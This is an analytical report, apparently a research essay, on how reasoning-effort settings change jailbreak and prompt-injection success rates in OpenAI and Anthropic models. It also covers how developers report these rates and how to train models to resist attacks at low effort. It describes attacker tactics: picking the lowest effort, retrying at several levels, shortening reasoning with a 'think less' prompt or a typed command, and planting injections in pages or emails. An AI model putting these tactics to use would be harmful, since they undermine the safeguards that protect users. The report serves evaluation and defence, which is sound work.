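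Results also vary with the surface, or the kind of environment in which the model works. Anthropic reports injection robustness separately for coding, computer use and browser use. An average would hide large differences between surfaces. For Claude Opus 4.6, repeated attacks usually succeeded through a graphical interface but never in a constrained coding environment. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, but scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests.

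For older Claude models, a tester could compare results with thinking on and off. Customers can't switch thinking on or off in Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, so the useful comparison for these models is between low and max effort, or between two measured amounts of reasoning.

The table lists the conditions that OpenAI and Anthropic reported for some of their main results. "None given" means that the text accompanying the result does not mention an effort level.

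| Model and test | Effort level | System-level safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August), known injections in connected services | Lowest in use, if the general rule applies | Not stated | 100.0% resisted |
| GPT-6 Astra, fixed jailbreaks | None given | Off | 91.5% to 98.3% refused |
| GPT-6 Astra, indirect injections | None given | Not stated | 99.79% resisted |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan injections | None given | "Safeguards-enabled" version | 8.5% ASR@15 |
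| GPT-6 Astra, office tasks | None given | Approval policy on | 3.0% misaligned outcomes |
| GPT-6 Astra, getting around warnings | Maximum | Off | 19% of runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6, injections through a graphical interface | Extended thinking on | Off, then on | 78.6%, then 57.1% ASR@200 |

These scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared ten weeks after the 5.1 card, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who reruns a developer's tests at other effort levels has little time before the developer releases a successor.

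### Instant, thinking and pro versions

Before effort settings became common in ChatGPT, OpenAI often tested separate models rather than different effort levels. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a system with a fast model for most questions and a reasoning model for harder ones. A router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools it needed and any explicit request to think hard. Users who reached their usage limit got a smaller version of each model. Even with a separate score for every model, users could not be sure which score applied to their next answer.

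Robustness can change in opposite directions in thinking and instant models. In its card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI compared each version with its GPT-5.1 counterpart on a harder selection of StrongREJECT jailbreak prompts. The thinking version did better and the instant version did worse. OpenAI attributed some of the instant model's errors to the grader but concluded that the rest seemed to be a real regression on some requests for illicit help. A single score for GPT-5.2 would have hidden this difference. The two versions differ in more than reasoning length, so the result does not isolate the effect of effort.

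Developers sometimes do not test the highest settings separately for safety. With GPT-5, OpenAI offered a "pro" version that ran the reasoning model with additional parallel computation. It did not repeat its safety evaluations on this version because it considered the reasoning model's results "strong proxies".

There is a good case for using the reasoning model's scores for the pro version. The pro version used the same trained model, so it had learned the same rules, and in most jailbreak studies more computation improved robustness or made no difference. On that evidence, the scores would, if anything, slightly understate the pro version's robustness. Repeating every test at the most expensive setting would also take money and time that OpenAI could spend on finding new attacks.

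The case is weaker for agents, and it has weakened as models have become more capable. In the robot-arm study, harm became more common at high effort, and Apollo saw a clear change in Astra's reasoning between xhigh and max. Parallel computation may also behave differently from a longer chain of thought. Suppose a system writes eight drafts and picks the best, and each draft has a 3% chance of complying with a harmful request. The chance that at least one draft complies is 1 − 0.97^8, or about 22%. If the selection step favors refusals, the system is safer than the model alone, but if it favors the most complete and useful answer, the system could be several times more likely to comply. Testing only the model cannot distinguish these cases because it skips the selection step.

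## Which effort levels do people actually run?

When OpenAI states the effort level of a safety test, it is usually the lowest level in use or the maximum, while many users run a level in between. People who never change the setting get the default, which in late 2026 is usually medium or high for programmers and Instant, the fastest level, on ChatGPT's free plan. Companies often change these defaults, sometimes without notice, and publish little about how many people choose a different level.

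### Defaults in late 2026

The table covers the API (the interface through which other programs call a model), the chat apps and the coding tools. The API rows draw on Anthropic's documentation of effort and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. The chat rows draw on OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*. The default for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes from a blog post, maju-tech's *LLM Reasoning Modes (3/6)* (2026). The default for Codex comes from HexDocs' *Models and Reasoning Configuration*, which documents a Codex toolkit for the programming language Elixir.

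| Where | Model or plan | Levels available | Default | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high | November 2026 |
| Claude API | Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | November 2026 |
| OpenAI API | GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | November 2026 |
| OpenAI API | GPT-6.1 Terra | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | November 2026 |
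| OpenAI API | GPT-6 Astra | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | none marked in the guide | November 2026 |
| ChatGPT | Free, Go | Instant, plus a Think button | Instant | November 2026 |
| ChatGPT | Plus | Instant, Medium, High | earlier choice carries over | November 2026 |
| ChatGPT | Pro, Business, Enterprise | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High, Pro | earlier choice carries over | November 2026 |
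| Claude apps | Recent models | Low, Medium, High, Extra high, Max | varies by model, marked in the menu | December 2026 |
| Claude Code | Claude models | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high | June 2026 |
| Codex | Through the Elixir toolkit | varies by model | medium | undated |

Two programs that both omit the effort setting can run at different levels. On the Claude API, omitting effort is the same as requesting the default, so a program that moves from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting effort drops from high to medium. OpenAI's guide does not mark a default for GPT-6 Astra, though the company elsewhere describes medium as the default configuration for most workloads.

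Developers who do set the level often have reasons to go below the default. OpenAI recommends low effort for customer support and chat assistants. Support chatbots are among the products most exposed to jailbreaks because they take messages from anyone. On models that allow it, OpenAI suggests "none" for voice products and other work where speed is critical. Anthropic suggests medium or low for chat on Sonnet 5.5, and low for subagents, which handle parts of a task for a main agent. The first sample request in OpenAI's guide to reasoning models sets GPT-6.2 Astra to low, so developers who copy it will run OpenAI's strongest public model at low effort unless they change the setting.

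The price of reasoning explains much of this advice. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, and its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a price of $50 per million output tokens. At that price, the reasoning for 1,000 requests costs $25 if each uses 500 tokens and $1,000 if each uses 20,000. The announcement reports the best benchmark scores each model reached at any effort level, so a customer who lowers the effort level to save money may get less than the advertised performance.

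Both companies advise developers to compare effort levels on their own tasks and to use higher ones only where they measure a gain. This is sensible, but a comparison of answer quality will not reveal a loss of robustness unless it includes attacks.

Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* reports that, in coding tools, Claude also reads fewer files at lower effort and is more likely to ask the user for context instead of searching for it. This could help or hurt safety, since the agent checks less but gives the user more chances to step in.

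### How the defaults have moved

ChatGPT's default thinking time fell soon after the launch of GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), subscribers could choose how long GPT-5 reasoned from September 17, 2025. The new default, Standard, was shorter than the level Plus subscribers had been getting, which OpenAI now named Extended. OpenAI said it had heard that answers could take longer than people liked. Users who wanted the longer thinking time had to select Extended, and ChatGPT then remembered the choice.

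OpenAI announced that reduction on the day it happened, but its release notes did not mention the next one until February 4, 2026. On January 10, OpenAI had lowered the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The change also shortened Extended by mistake. OpenAI made another small cut to Standard on February 3 and restored Extended to its earlier level on February 4. It reported all these changes in a single note that day.

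For 25 days, people who had chosen a longer setting got less reasoning than before, although the model and setting names stayed the same. A robustness test of "GPT-5.2 Thinking, Extended" from December would not have described the product they were using in January. OpenAI did not give the size of any of the cuts, so nobody outside the company can estimate how much they weakened protection, if at all. OpenAI did say that it periodically adjusts default thinking times.

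The labels have changed too. In June 2026 OpenAI renamed Standard to Medium, Extended to High and Heavy to Extra High, and removed Light from the menu. Light remained in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer office tasks. On October 26, OpenAI told some Plus and Pro users that one of Work's default presets might have changed from GPT-6.1 Sol at Light to GPT-6.1 Terra at Medium, which changes both the model and the effort level. On Claude, the chat app's "Extra" was the same level as "xhigh" in Claude Code, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Effort Settings*, a guide from May 2026. The guide listed high as the chat app's default for Opus 4.8 and the effort control as available on every plan, including the free one.

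When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it raised Claude Code's default effort from high to xhigh on every plan, including for people who had never touched the setting, according to the how-to site All Things How. The site estimated that token use roughly doubles between those two levels on long agent runs, and reported that Anthropic raised subscribers' usage limits to compensate. The API default for the same model was high, so people using Claude Code ran it one level higher than people calling it from their own programs, unless either had changed the setting. By June, maju-tech listed Claude Code's default as high, so the increase seems not to have lasted.

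There is weaker evidence of an earlier reduction. In April 2026, a post on DEV Community, a site where programmers publish articles, complained that Claude's default effort was medium and said an Anthropic product manager had confirmed it. Anthropic's documentation gives high as the API default for the Claude models of that period, so the complaint probably concerned Claude Code or another app. The post argued that no provider can afford full capability for every request, and that companies should tell developers which defaults they use. If the post is accurate, at least some users learned of the lower default from a complaint and an employee's reply.

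On the API, defaults have mostly changed along with the model. maju-tech's *LLM Reasoning Modes (5/6)* (2026) describes how the available levels and the default change with each generation of OpenAI models. Anthropic lowered its default from high to medium under a new model name, Opus 5.5, and documents the change clearly. Developers who read the documentation before switching can keep the old level by adding one line.

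### What is known about use

The best-known figures come from a post on X by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in August 2025, a few days after GPT-5 came out. He wrote that the share of users on a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% on the free plan, and from 7% to 24% on Plus. These figures count anyone who used a reasoning model at least once that day, so the share of messages that got extended reasoning was probably smaller.

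The figures are also old. At the time, ChatGPT switched some questions to a reasoning model automatically, so a person could count toward the 7% without choosing one. OpenAI ended this switching for Free and Go users in December 2025 and for Plus and Pro users in September 2026, except for safety purposes. But free users have had a Think button since August 2026, which may have led people who had never opened a model menu to try reasoning. The current share could be higher or lower than Altman's figure.

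More recent evidence is indirect. In June 2026 OpenAI called GPT-5.5 Instant its most-used model in ChatGPT. This suggests that most ChatGPT conversations happen at or near the lowest setting, as does OpenAI's reason for running the August safety tests at that setting, but OpenAI gave no figure for the share.

The release notes and help pages for ChatGPT don't give the share of users or messages at each effort level, and Anthropic's documentation of effort doesn't give it for Claude. There also appears to be no public breakdown by effort level for API traffic or coding tools. The lack of API data is a serious gap because companies build customer-facing chatbots and agents on the API and choose the effort level for everyone who uses them.

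Open-source code gives a partial view of those choices. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) searched 692 open-source projects that call language models, with about 171,000 source files, for nine poor coding practices, including leaving the reasoning effort unset. They found at least one of the nine in 73.5% of the projects. The proportion that leaves effort unset is probably well below that, because the figure also counts practices such as failing to specify a fixed model version. When the researchers compared the search tool's results with files they had checked by hand, 91.3% of the problems it flagged were real, and it found 71.8% of the real problems.

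When effort is left unset, the current default is medium on GPT-6.1 Sol and high on Claude Fable 5.2. A project that fixes neither the model version nor the effort could get a different model at a different level without anyone editing its code.

### Why users may not know their level

Even a person who has chosen an effort level may not know how much reasoning a particular answer received. Anthropic says Claude may skip thinking for simple queries at medium effort, so changing the default from high to medium can affect whether the model reasons at all on some requests. Programmers can check the token count. Users of the Claude apps see a timer while the model thinks, but it does not show the effort level.

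Usage limits can also change the level in the middle of a conversation. When ChatGPT subscribers reach their limit for thinking, ChatGPT may switch them to another available model. On the $200 Pro plan, reaching the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro moves the user to GPT-5.6 at Medium, a weaker model at a lower setting. In mid-2026, according to OpenAI, people on the Go plan could send only ten messages every five hours with thinking turned on.

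On Claude's Enterprise plan, an employer's administrators can also remove effort levels for some roles or set the level at which every new chat starts. Free users of ChatGPT can be unsure which model they are getting, because OpenAI's October release notes list GPT-6 Luna while its November help page still lists GPT-5.6 Luna.

The effort level is hardest to see when people use a model through another company's software. Some of that software does not let them choose the level. Deepgram, which sells tools for building voice agents, began to let customers set the effort of OpenAI's reasoning models only in March 2026, and then only to low, medium or high (*Reasoning mode for OpenAI thinking models*, 2026). OpenAI's own models for live speech default to low. In *GPT-realtime model default reasoning*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, nbo2 asked what the default was, and the person who answered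 noted that the reference documentation did not give it.

Other software offers the setting but can describe it misleadingly. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning* documents an agent-building tool that lets developers set thinking to "none". On OpenAI models older than GPT-5.6, this only switches off the tool's own control, and the model still reasons at its default level. The developer gets more reasoning than expected, which is the safer kind of mistake in most of the jailbreak tests.

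LangChain, a library that many programmers use to connect their software to language models, can lead to the opposite mistake. It leaves Claude's effort unset unless the programmer chooses a level, and its reference page describes this as equivalent to high. That was true of the models the page covers, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but a programmer who relied on it with Opus 5.5 would get medium. Vercel, which gives developers access to many companies' models through one interface, warns that its catalog does not list default effort levels and refers developers to OpenAI's documentation.

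With some open models, even the person writing the prompt may be able to choose the effort level. *Reasoning effort*, documentation from Doubleword, a company that hosts open models, explains that certain versions of Qwen3 turn thinking off when the latest user message ends with a short command. If a company launched a chatbot with thinking on, a customer who knew the command could turn thinking off unless the company filtered out the command.

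## Do high-effort figures overstate the protection users get?

A robustness figure measured at high effort overstates a user's protection only when three conditions hold: the model resists attacks better at higher effort, the tester used higher effort than the user does, and no safeguard that works regardless of effort makes up the difference. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models come closest to a documented case. For the current commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, public evidence doesn't settle all three.

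### How often the conditions hold

Models often don't become more robust as reasoning effort rises. Seven outside studies compared a model's lowest and highest tested settings. Two found that failures fell by more than half at the highest setting, and both used attacks that the researchers had fixed in advance. Three found little or no change, and in the other two at least one kind of harm became more common as effort rose. These counts depend on what researchers chose to test, so they don't show how often effort matters in practice.

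Easy tests can also hide the effect of reasoning effort. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tests harmful requests that are placed in a text either whole or split into pieces. At its default effort, gpt-oss-120b gave safe answers to at least 98% of the whole requests at every text length, so higher effort could hardly have improved the result. On the split requests in 64,000 tokens of text, it was safe only 37% to 44% of the time, and high effort made a large difference. A score near 100% on well-known attacks is therefore weak evidence of whether effort matters for that model.

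Testers don't always use a higher effort than users do. OpenAI ran its August 2026 safety tests at the lowest setting it deploys, so if robustness rises with effort, those figures understate protection for anyone on a higher setting. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* ran its main comparison of 15 models at their default settings, which customers get if they change nothing. Most models in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran had thinking turned off. The clearest case of testing at a higher effort than users choose is OpenAI's alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra, which used maximum effort, but high effort is probably the harsher condition for those tests. OpenAI doesn't state the effort level for Astra's jailbreak and prompt injection scores, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it matches what users get.

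Safeguards around the model narrow the gap in absolute terms, but they may leave the ratio unchanged. Suppose a filter blocks a share s of the harmful answers that get past the model, whatever the effort. If the model fails at a rate f, the whole product fails at a rate of

f × (1 − s).

If a model fails 73.0% of the time at low effort and 19.6% at high effort, adding a filter that blocks 95% of failures at both settings lowers those rates to 3.7% and 1.0%. The difference shrinks from 53 points to under three, but low effort still lets through 3.7 times as many attacks. The ratio would narrow too if the filter were best at catching blunt attacks, since longer reasoning probably stops many of the same ones.

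Real safeguards vary widely in how much they block. In SecureBio's screening test, the protected versions of GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request, and a safeguard that strong makes the effort setting irrelevant. Repeated injections against Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface still succeeded more than half the time with safeguards on, so effort could still make a large difference there. Monitors that read the model's reasoning also depend on effort, since they generally catch less when the chain of thought is short.

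With gpt-oss, all three conditions can hold. Higher effort makes the model much more robust, anyone can download it and run it at low effort, and it comes without the filters in OpenAI's products, though operators can add their own. An operator who quoted the high-effort results for a service running at low effort would seriously overstate its protection against this kind of attack.

### Who sets the effort?

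Whether a figure applies also depends on who controls the setting, which differs from one threat to another.

| Threat | Who sets the effort | Result that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak through the attacker's own API account | The attacker | The worst across all available settings |
| Jailbreak of a company's chatbot | The company | The one at the company's setting, or worse if prompts can shorten the reasoning |
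| Indirect prompt injection | The victim, or the maker of the victim's software | Usually the one at the default |
| Harmful action by an agent with no attacker | The user or the company | The one at that person's setting, which may be worse at high effort |

A jailbreaker with an API account can choose the effort setting on every request. If a model is least robust at low effort, this attacker will use low effort, whatever the default is and whatever other customers use. In that case, protection against this attacker depends on the model's robustness at the lowest setting the developer offers, which is "low" on GPT-6 Astra and "none" on GPT-6.1 Terra. Removing the lowest settings would help against this attacker, but changing the default would not.

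The same attacker can also try a prompt at several effort levels, which may work better than staying at the weakest one. Suppose 20 of 100 harmful requests get through at low effort and eight at high effort, with five getting through at both. An attacker who tries both levels succeeds on 23 requests, which is more than the figure for either level alone. This could matter in practice because a model can fail at higher effort on cases it handled at lower effort.

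Someone attacking a company's chatbot can't change the reasoning effort the company chose. They may still be able to shorten the reasoning, as Zaremba and colleagues did with their "think less" attack on o1-mini, or switch it off with a typed command on some open models. Here too, the setting doesn't fully determine how much the model reasons.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker usually has no access to the victim's settings. The assistant runs at the effort level its user or maker chose, usually the default. If the attacker plants text on a public page, the attack's success rate is an average over the effort levels of the assistants that read it. But an attacker who knows that a particular product runs at low effort can target its users, and the average then understates their risk.

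### A worked example

To see how much the setting could matter, assume that 50% of requests run at low effort, 35% at medium and 15% at high. This mix is an assumption for illustration, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the real one. The average failure rate is

0.50 × f(low) + 0.35 × f(medium) + 0.15 × f(high),

where f is the failure rate at each level. The table applies the formula to two tests of robustness and to the robot-arm tasks of Sun and Zhang.

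| Test | Low | Medium | High | Average for the assumed mix | Average divided by high-effort rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, split harmful requests | 73.0% | 35.4% | 19.6% | about 52% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompt injection, ASR@10 | 48.4% | 45.0% | 43.6% | about 46% | 1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, harmful outcomes with a robot arm | 72.2% | 75.0% | 94.3% | about 76% | 0.8 |

At high effort, about one attack in five succeeds against gpt-oss, but the average across this mix is about one in two. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the high-effort figure is close to the average. On the robot arm, the high-effort figure makes the model look more dangerous than it would be for most users, but only because the model is clumsier at lower effort.

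The low-effort average for gpt-oss is hard to reconcile with the model's safe rates at individual text lengths, but high-effort figures still understate failures when those rates are used instead. With no added text, the assumed mix gives a failure rate of 18%, against 8% at high effort, a factor of 2.3. With 64,000 tokens of added text, it gives 71% against 37%, a factor of 1.9. The factor using the averages is 2.6.

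The mix of effort levels matters a great deal for gpt-oss and hardly at all for Terra. If 80% of requests ran at low effort, 15% at medium and 5% at high, the average would be 65% for gpt-oss and 48% for Terra. If 10% ran at low, 20% at medium and 70% at high, the averages would be 28% and 44%. If every request ran at low effort, the high-effort figure would be too low by a factor of 3.7 for gpt-oss and 1.1 for Terra. No mix of the three levels would make the error larger, so a reader who knows the results at each level can bound it without knowing how people use the model.

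The 52% and the 46% also describe different situations. In the gpt-oss test the attacker writes the whole prompt, so an attacker with direct access would pick low effort and succeed 73% of the time. The 52% would apply to someone who tried the attack on many companies' chatbots, set to the assumed mix of effort levels. In the Terra test the attacker plants text for someone else's agent to read, so 46% is the share of cases in which at least one of ten attempts would work, given the assumed mix of effort levels among victims.

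Estimates of users' protection against prompt injection should weight each effort level by its share of the requests that expose a model to planted text, not its share of users or messages. Someone chatting at the lowest level may never have the model open a web page, while coding agents, which default to medium or high, routinely read files and issues written by strangers. Requests exposed to injection therefore probably run at higher effort than requests overall, which would make the high-effort figure less misleading.

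### How large is the effort effect beside others?

Terra's result also shows that a robustness figure can mislead for reasons unrelated to effort. Yin and colleagues ran their main comparison at medium effort. Attackers trained directly against GPT-5.6 Terra with either of two earlier methods never succeeded, but one trained first on two easier models reached an ASR@10 of 45.0%. The stronger attacker raised the figure by 45 points, whereas varying effort from low to high changed it by less than five. A developer who had tested Terra only with the weaker attackers would have published a perfect score at every effort level.

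The choice of model also mattered more than effort. The attacker trained against Terra reached an ASR@10 of 7.3% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in the same family, and 47.3% against GPT-6 Luna. The result for Sol is probably too low, because Yin and colleagues could not afford to train the attacker against it. When they continued training against another company's model, Muse Spark 1.2, the attacker's ASR@10 against that model rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. Still, if Sol and Terra differ in GPT-6.1 as they did in GPT-5.6, people whose ChatGPT Work preset moved from Sol at Light to Terra at Medium in October got less protection against injection despite the higher effort label.

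The choice of harmful requests also has a large effect on measured safety. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, gpt-oss-120b at default effort was safe on about 40% of split requests from AdvBench and about 69% of those from HarmBench, another standard collection, when 64,000 tokens of text surrounded them. These figures are averages over the three ways of splitting the requests. The 29-point difference is larger than the 23-point gain from medium to high effort at the same length. Comparing one developer's high-effort score with another's low-effort score on a different set of prompts therefore shows almost nothing about effort.

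### The case for testing at high effort

The argument for testing at high effort is strongest for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* argues that evaluators have to test models at the upper limit of their abilities to identify dangerous capabilities. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for example with better prompts or tools. OpenAI follows the same reasoning when it runs its capability tests at maximum effort. Ability generally rises with effort, so a model that cannot do something dangerous at max probably cannot do it at lower settings either, and one test can cover them all.

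The same logic applies to misbehavior that takes skill, such as getting around a barrier or completing a harmful task with a robot arm. These failures are likely to be most common at maximum effort, so a figure measured there may understate how safe the model is for ordinary users, which is a better error for a safety test than overstating it.

A developer who tested only at the lowest setting could also miss a peak in attack success at a slightly higher setting, like the one Zaremba and colleagues found in some of their arithmetic tests.

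### The case against relying on it

Attack success can rise, fall or stay flat as reasoning effort increases, so the rate measured at one setting isn't an upper limit for the others. A capability test at maximum effort, by contrast, can stand in for tests at lower settings because ability mostly rises with effort.

Yin and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Terra's overall attack success rate (ASR) on one benchmark fell steadily from low to high effort, but this trend did not hold within task types.

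| Tasks | Low | Medium | High | Least robust setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 62.8% | 58.3% | 61.1% | Low |
| Daily life | 44.5% | 45.0% | 41.0% | Medium |
| Shopping | 38.3% | 31.7% | 28.9% | Low |

These are ASR@10 figures. For a single attempt, the least robust setting on GitHub tasks changes again, to high effort. Most of the differences are within the margin of error, which is about seven points for the 180 GitHub cases. The table shows that a tester who wanted to run only one setting could not have known in advance which one to pick, but it does not prove that medium effort is the weakest setting for daily-life tasks.

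*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* reports large gains but treats effort as a diagnostic tool, not a defense, because changing it may also change a model's style of answer and how readily it applies its safety rules. An attack success rate depends on the model's configuration, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, so a rate measured at one effort level may not hold at another.

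### What evaluation rules ask for

The most detailed official provisions are in the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool, written by independent experts, that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may also show compliance in other ways, and the Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the rules on these models on August 2, 2026.

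The code requires signatories to minimize the risk of underestimating a model, and it gives "adapting test-time compute" (also called inference-time compute) as one way to do so. At a minimum, signatories must match the ability of the relevant misusers to draw out what a model can do, and the context in which the company expects people to use it. The code gives tools and supporting software as examples of context, but not effort.

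These two requirements point to different effort settings. Someone trying to misuse a model would choose whichever level worked best, perhaps low to get past a refusal and max for a difficult technical task. Most ordinary use is at the default. A company that took both requirements seriously would have to test at several levels, although the code never states this.

Under the code, signatories also have to test whether their safety measures work under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking. The code calls for test results to be valid outside the test environment. It suggests that companies document how test conditions differ from real ones and rerun tests under different conditions, including with safety measures of different strength. In risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that contribute to the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards,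 and those in wide use. A company that tested only a heavily protected version that few people use would not have tested the "model" in this sense.

The code is limited as a source of public robustness figures for two reasons. First, its specified risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale harmful manipulation, so it largely excludes an injection that gets an assistant to mark one user's email as read. Second, companies may give the details that show others can reproduce their tests to the EU's AI Office in confidence, so a regulator could know the effort level behind a score while customers do not.

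Government AI institutes give more specific advice on effort. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to report reasoning effort alongside results and to choose a level that fits the purpose of the test. The network includes the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and six other countries. It says evaluators should also state whether safeguards were on or off and justify the choice. It warns that the number of attempts affects results, and recommends worst-case statistics for assessing risk and averages for typical performance.

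That would be nearly everything a reader of a robustness score needs, but the network wrote the document for capability tests. It explicitly excludes safeguard testing, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. It also excludes agent tests, though it notes that many of the practices still apply to them. The advice on effort therefore covers the scores that developers already tend to report with an effort level, but not the jailbreak and injection scores that often lack one.

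The network built on an earlier American draft that is also voluntary and concerns automated benchmarks. NIST opened that draft for public comment until March 31, 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

Developers' reporting has followed the same division. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies against the EU code's provisions on drawing out a model's abilities. Its entry for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists adjusted computation in tests of cyber skills and of knowledge relevant to weapons. These tests measure what the model can do, not how its resistance to attack changes with effort.

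### What a robustness figure must state

Readers can use a robustness figure only if it comes with both the effort level and the number of reasoning tokens the model typically used. The effort level is only a request, so the token count is needed to show how much the model reasoned and whether the setting changed anything.

The developer also has to state whether system-level safeguards were turned on. If the safeguards depend on the length of the reasoning, as some monitors do, the developer needs to test them at more than one effort level.

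The number of attempts also matters. A single-attempt attack success rate (ASR) is a reasonable guide to an injection that an agent meets once, but an ASR measured over many attempts is more useful for judging the risk from a jailbreaker who can keep trying. Yin and colleagues' results show that reports of ASR should also describe the attacker, particularly whether the testers adapted the attack to the model or reused a fixed list of attacks.

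Finally, the figure should include the worst result across the settings that customers can choose. For jailbreaks, it is best to count a request as broken if it succeeds at any effort level, because an attacker can try them all. For indirect injection, the result at the default setting is more relevant, and the worst result shows how much a customer risks by changing that setting.

Reporting the worst of several results can overstate a model's failure rate. Suppose a model fails on exactly 5% of attacks at each of five effort levels, and a developer tests each level on a separate set of 400 prompts. Because of chance variation, the worst of the five results will average about 6.3%. Using the same prompts at every level shrinks this error somewhat. The International Network's advice for tuning tests, which is to choose the setting on one set of data and measure the final result on another,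 also solves the problem. A developer can also publish the results for all the levels with their margins of error, and let readers pick the one that matches their use.

Yin and colleagues come close to meeting these requirements for GPT-5.6 Terra. They report the effort level, the number of attempts, how they trained the attacker and the results at three effort levels. They do not report token counts or results above high effort, and they did not retrain the attacker for each level. If OpenAI published the same table for GPT-6 Astra's indirect injection score of 99.79%, a developer running Astra at low effort could tell whether that figure applied.

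## Can protection be made to hold at low effort?

A developer that finds its model less robust at low effort can publish the lower figure. It can also train the model to resist attacks with less reasoning, stop customers from choosing the lowest settings, or add protection that does not depend on the effort setting. Few studies of these remedies compared effort levels, so most of the evidence that they work at low effort is indirect.

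### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company built only to attack its other models. OpenAI set up many simulated tasks in which an attacker could plant an instruction, for example in an email, a web page banner or the output of a tool. It then trained GPT-Red and a group of defending models against each other by reinforcement learning. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a real failure. The defenders earned one for resisting the attack and still finishing the task, because otherwise they could earn the reward by doing nothing. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used it to write injections for the training of GPT-5.6.

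In a copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%. Its direct injections worked 0.05% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained on its attacks. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which worked about 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested for needless refusals and reports that the model's normal abilities did not suffer.

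Training GPT-Red took as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of its kind. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several messages and has limited ability to use injections hidden in images.

OpenAI doesn't give the effort level for any of these results. The model's parameters are the same at every level, so some of the trained resistance should carry over to low effort. Short reasoning does no harm if the model learned to ignore planted instructions immediately, but it may end too soon if the model learned to reason its way to ignoring them.

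The best available evidence comes from Yin and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.6 Terra, which belongs to the family that OpenAI trained this way. Terra was only slightly less robust at low effort than at high effort, but at both settings the attacker succeeded within ten attempts in almost half the cases. Without a version of Terra that didn't receive this training, nobody can tell whether the training kept the gap small.

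A developer could also train for low effort directly, by drawing an effort level e at random for each training example. The goal of adversarial training then becomes to minimize

E[ max over t in T of L(f(t(x), e), y) ],

where the average E now runs over effort levels as well as examples. The attacker would have to search for weaknesses at each level, which adds to the cost.

### Deciding before the reasoning starts

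A model that makes its safety decision before it begins to reason should not need much reasoning to be safe. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to do this. They started with small models that imitate DeepSeek-R1. These small models resisted jailbreaks well with thinking off and badly with it on. That is the reverse of what OpenAI found for o1, and it fits the evidence that reasoning helps mainly when a model has learned to reason about safety rules.

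Their method, PreSafe, first records which requests a safe model refuses. The safe model can be the same model with thinking off. A small text classifier learns to predict those refusals and then scores a larger set of requests. Next, the researchers attach a simple scoring layer to the reasoning model's internal representation of the prompt, before the chain of thought begins, and train the model on the combined objective

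L = L_task + λ · L_align.

L_task trains the model to refuse harmful requests immediately and reason normally about harmless ones. L_align measures how far the layer's score is from the classifier's, and λ sets the weight of L_align. The researchers discard the classifier and the layer after training, so PreSafe adds no computation when the model is in use.

*RAPO*, by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), puts the safety reasoning at the start of the chain of thought and makes it longer for harder requests. The researchers model a prompt as one harmful goal mixed with k harmless ones, and prove that in this simplified setting the number of safety-related reasoning steps must grow at least in proportion to k for the model to refuse.

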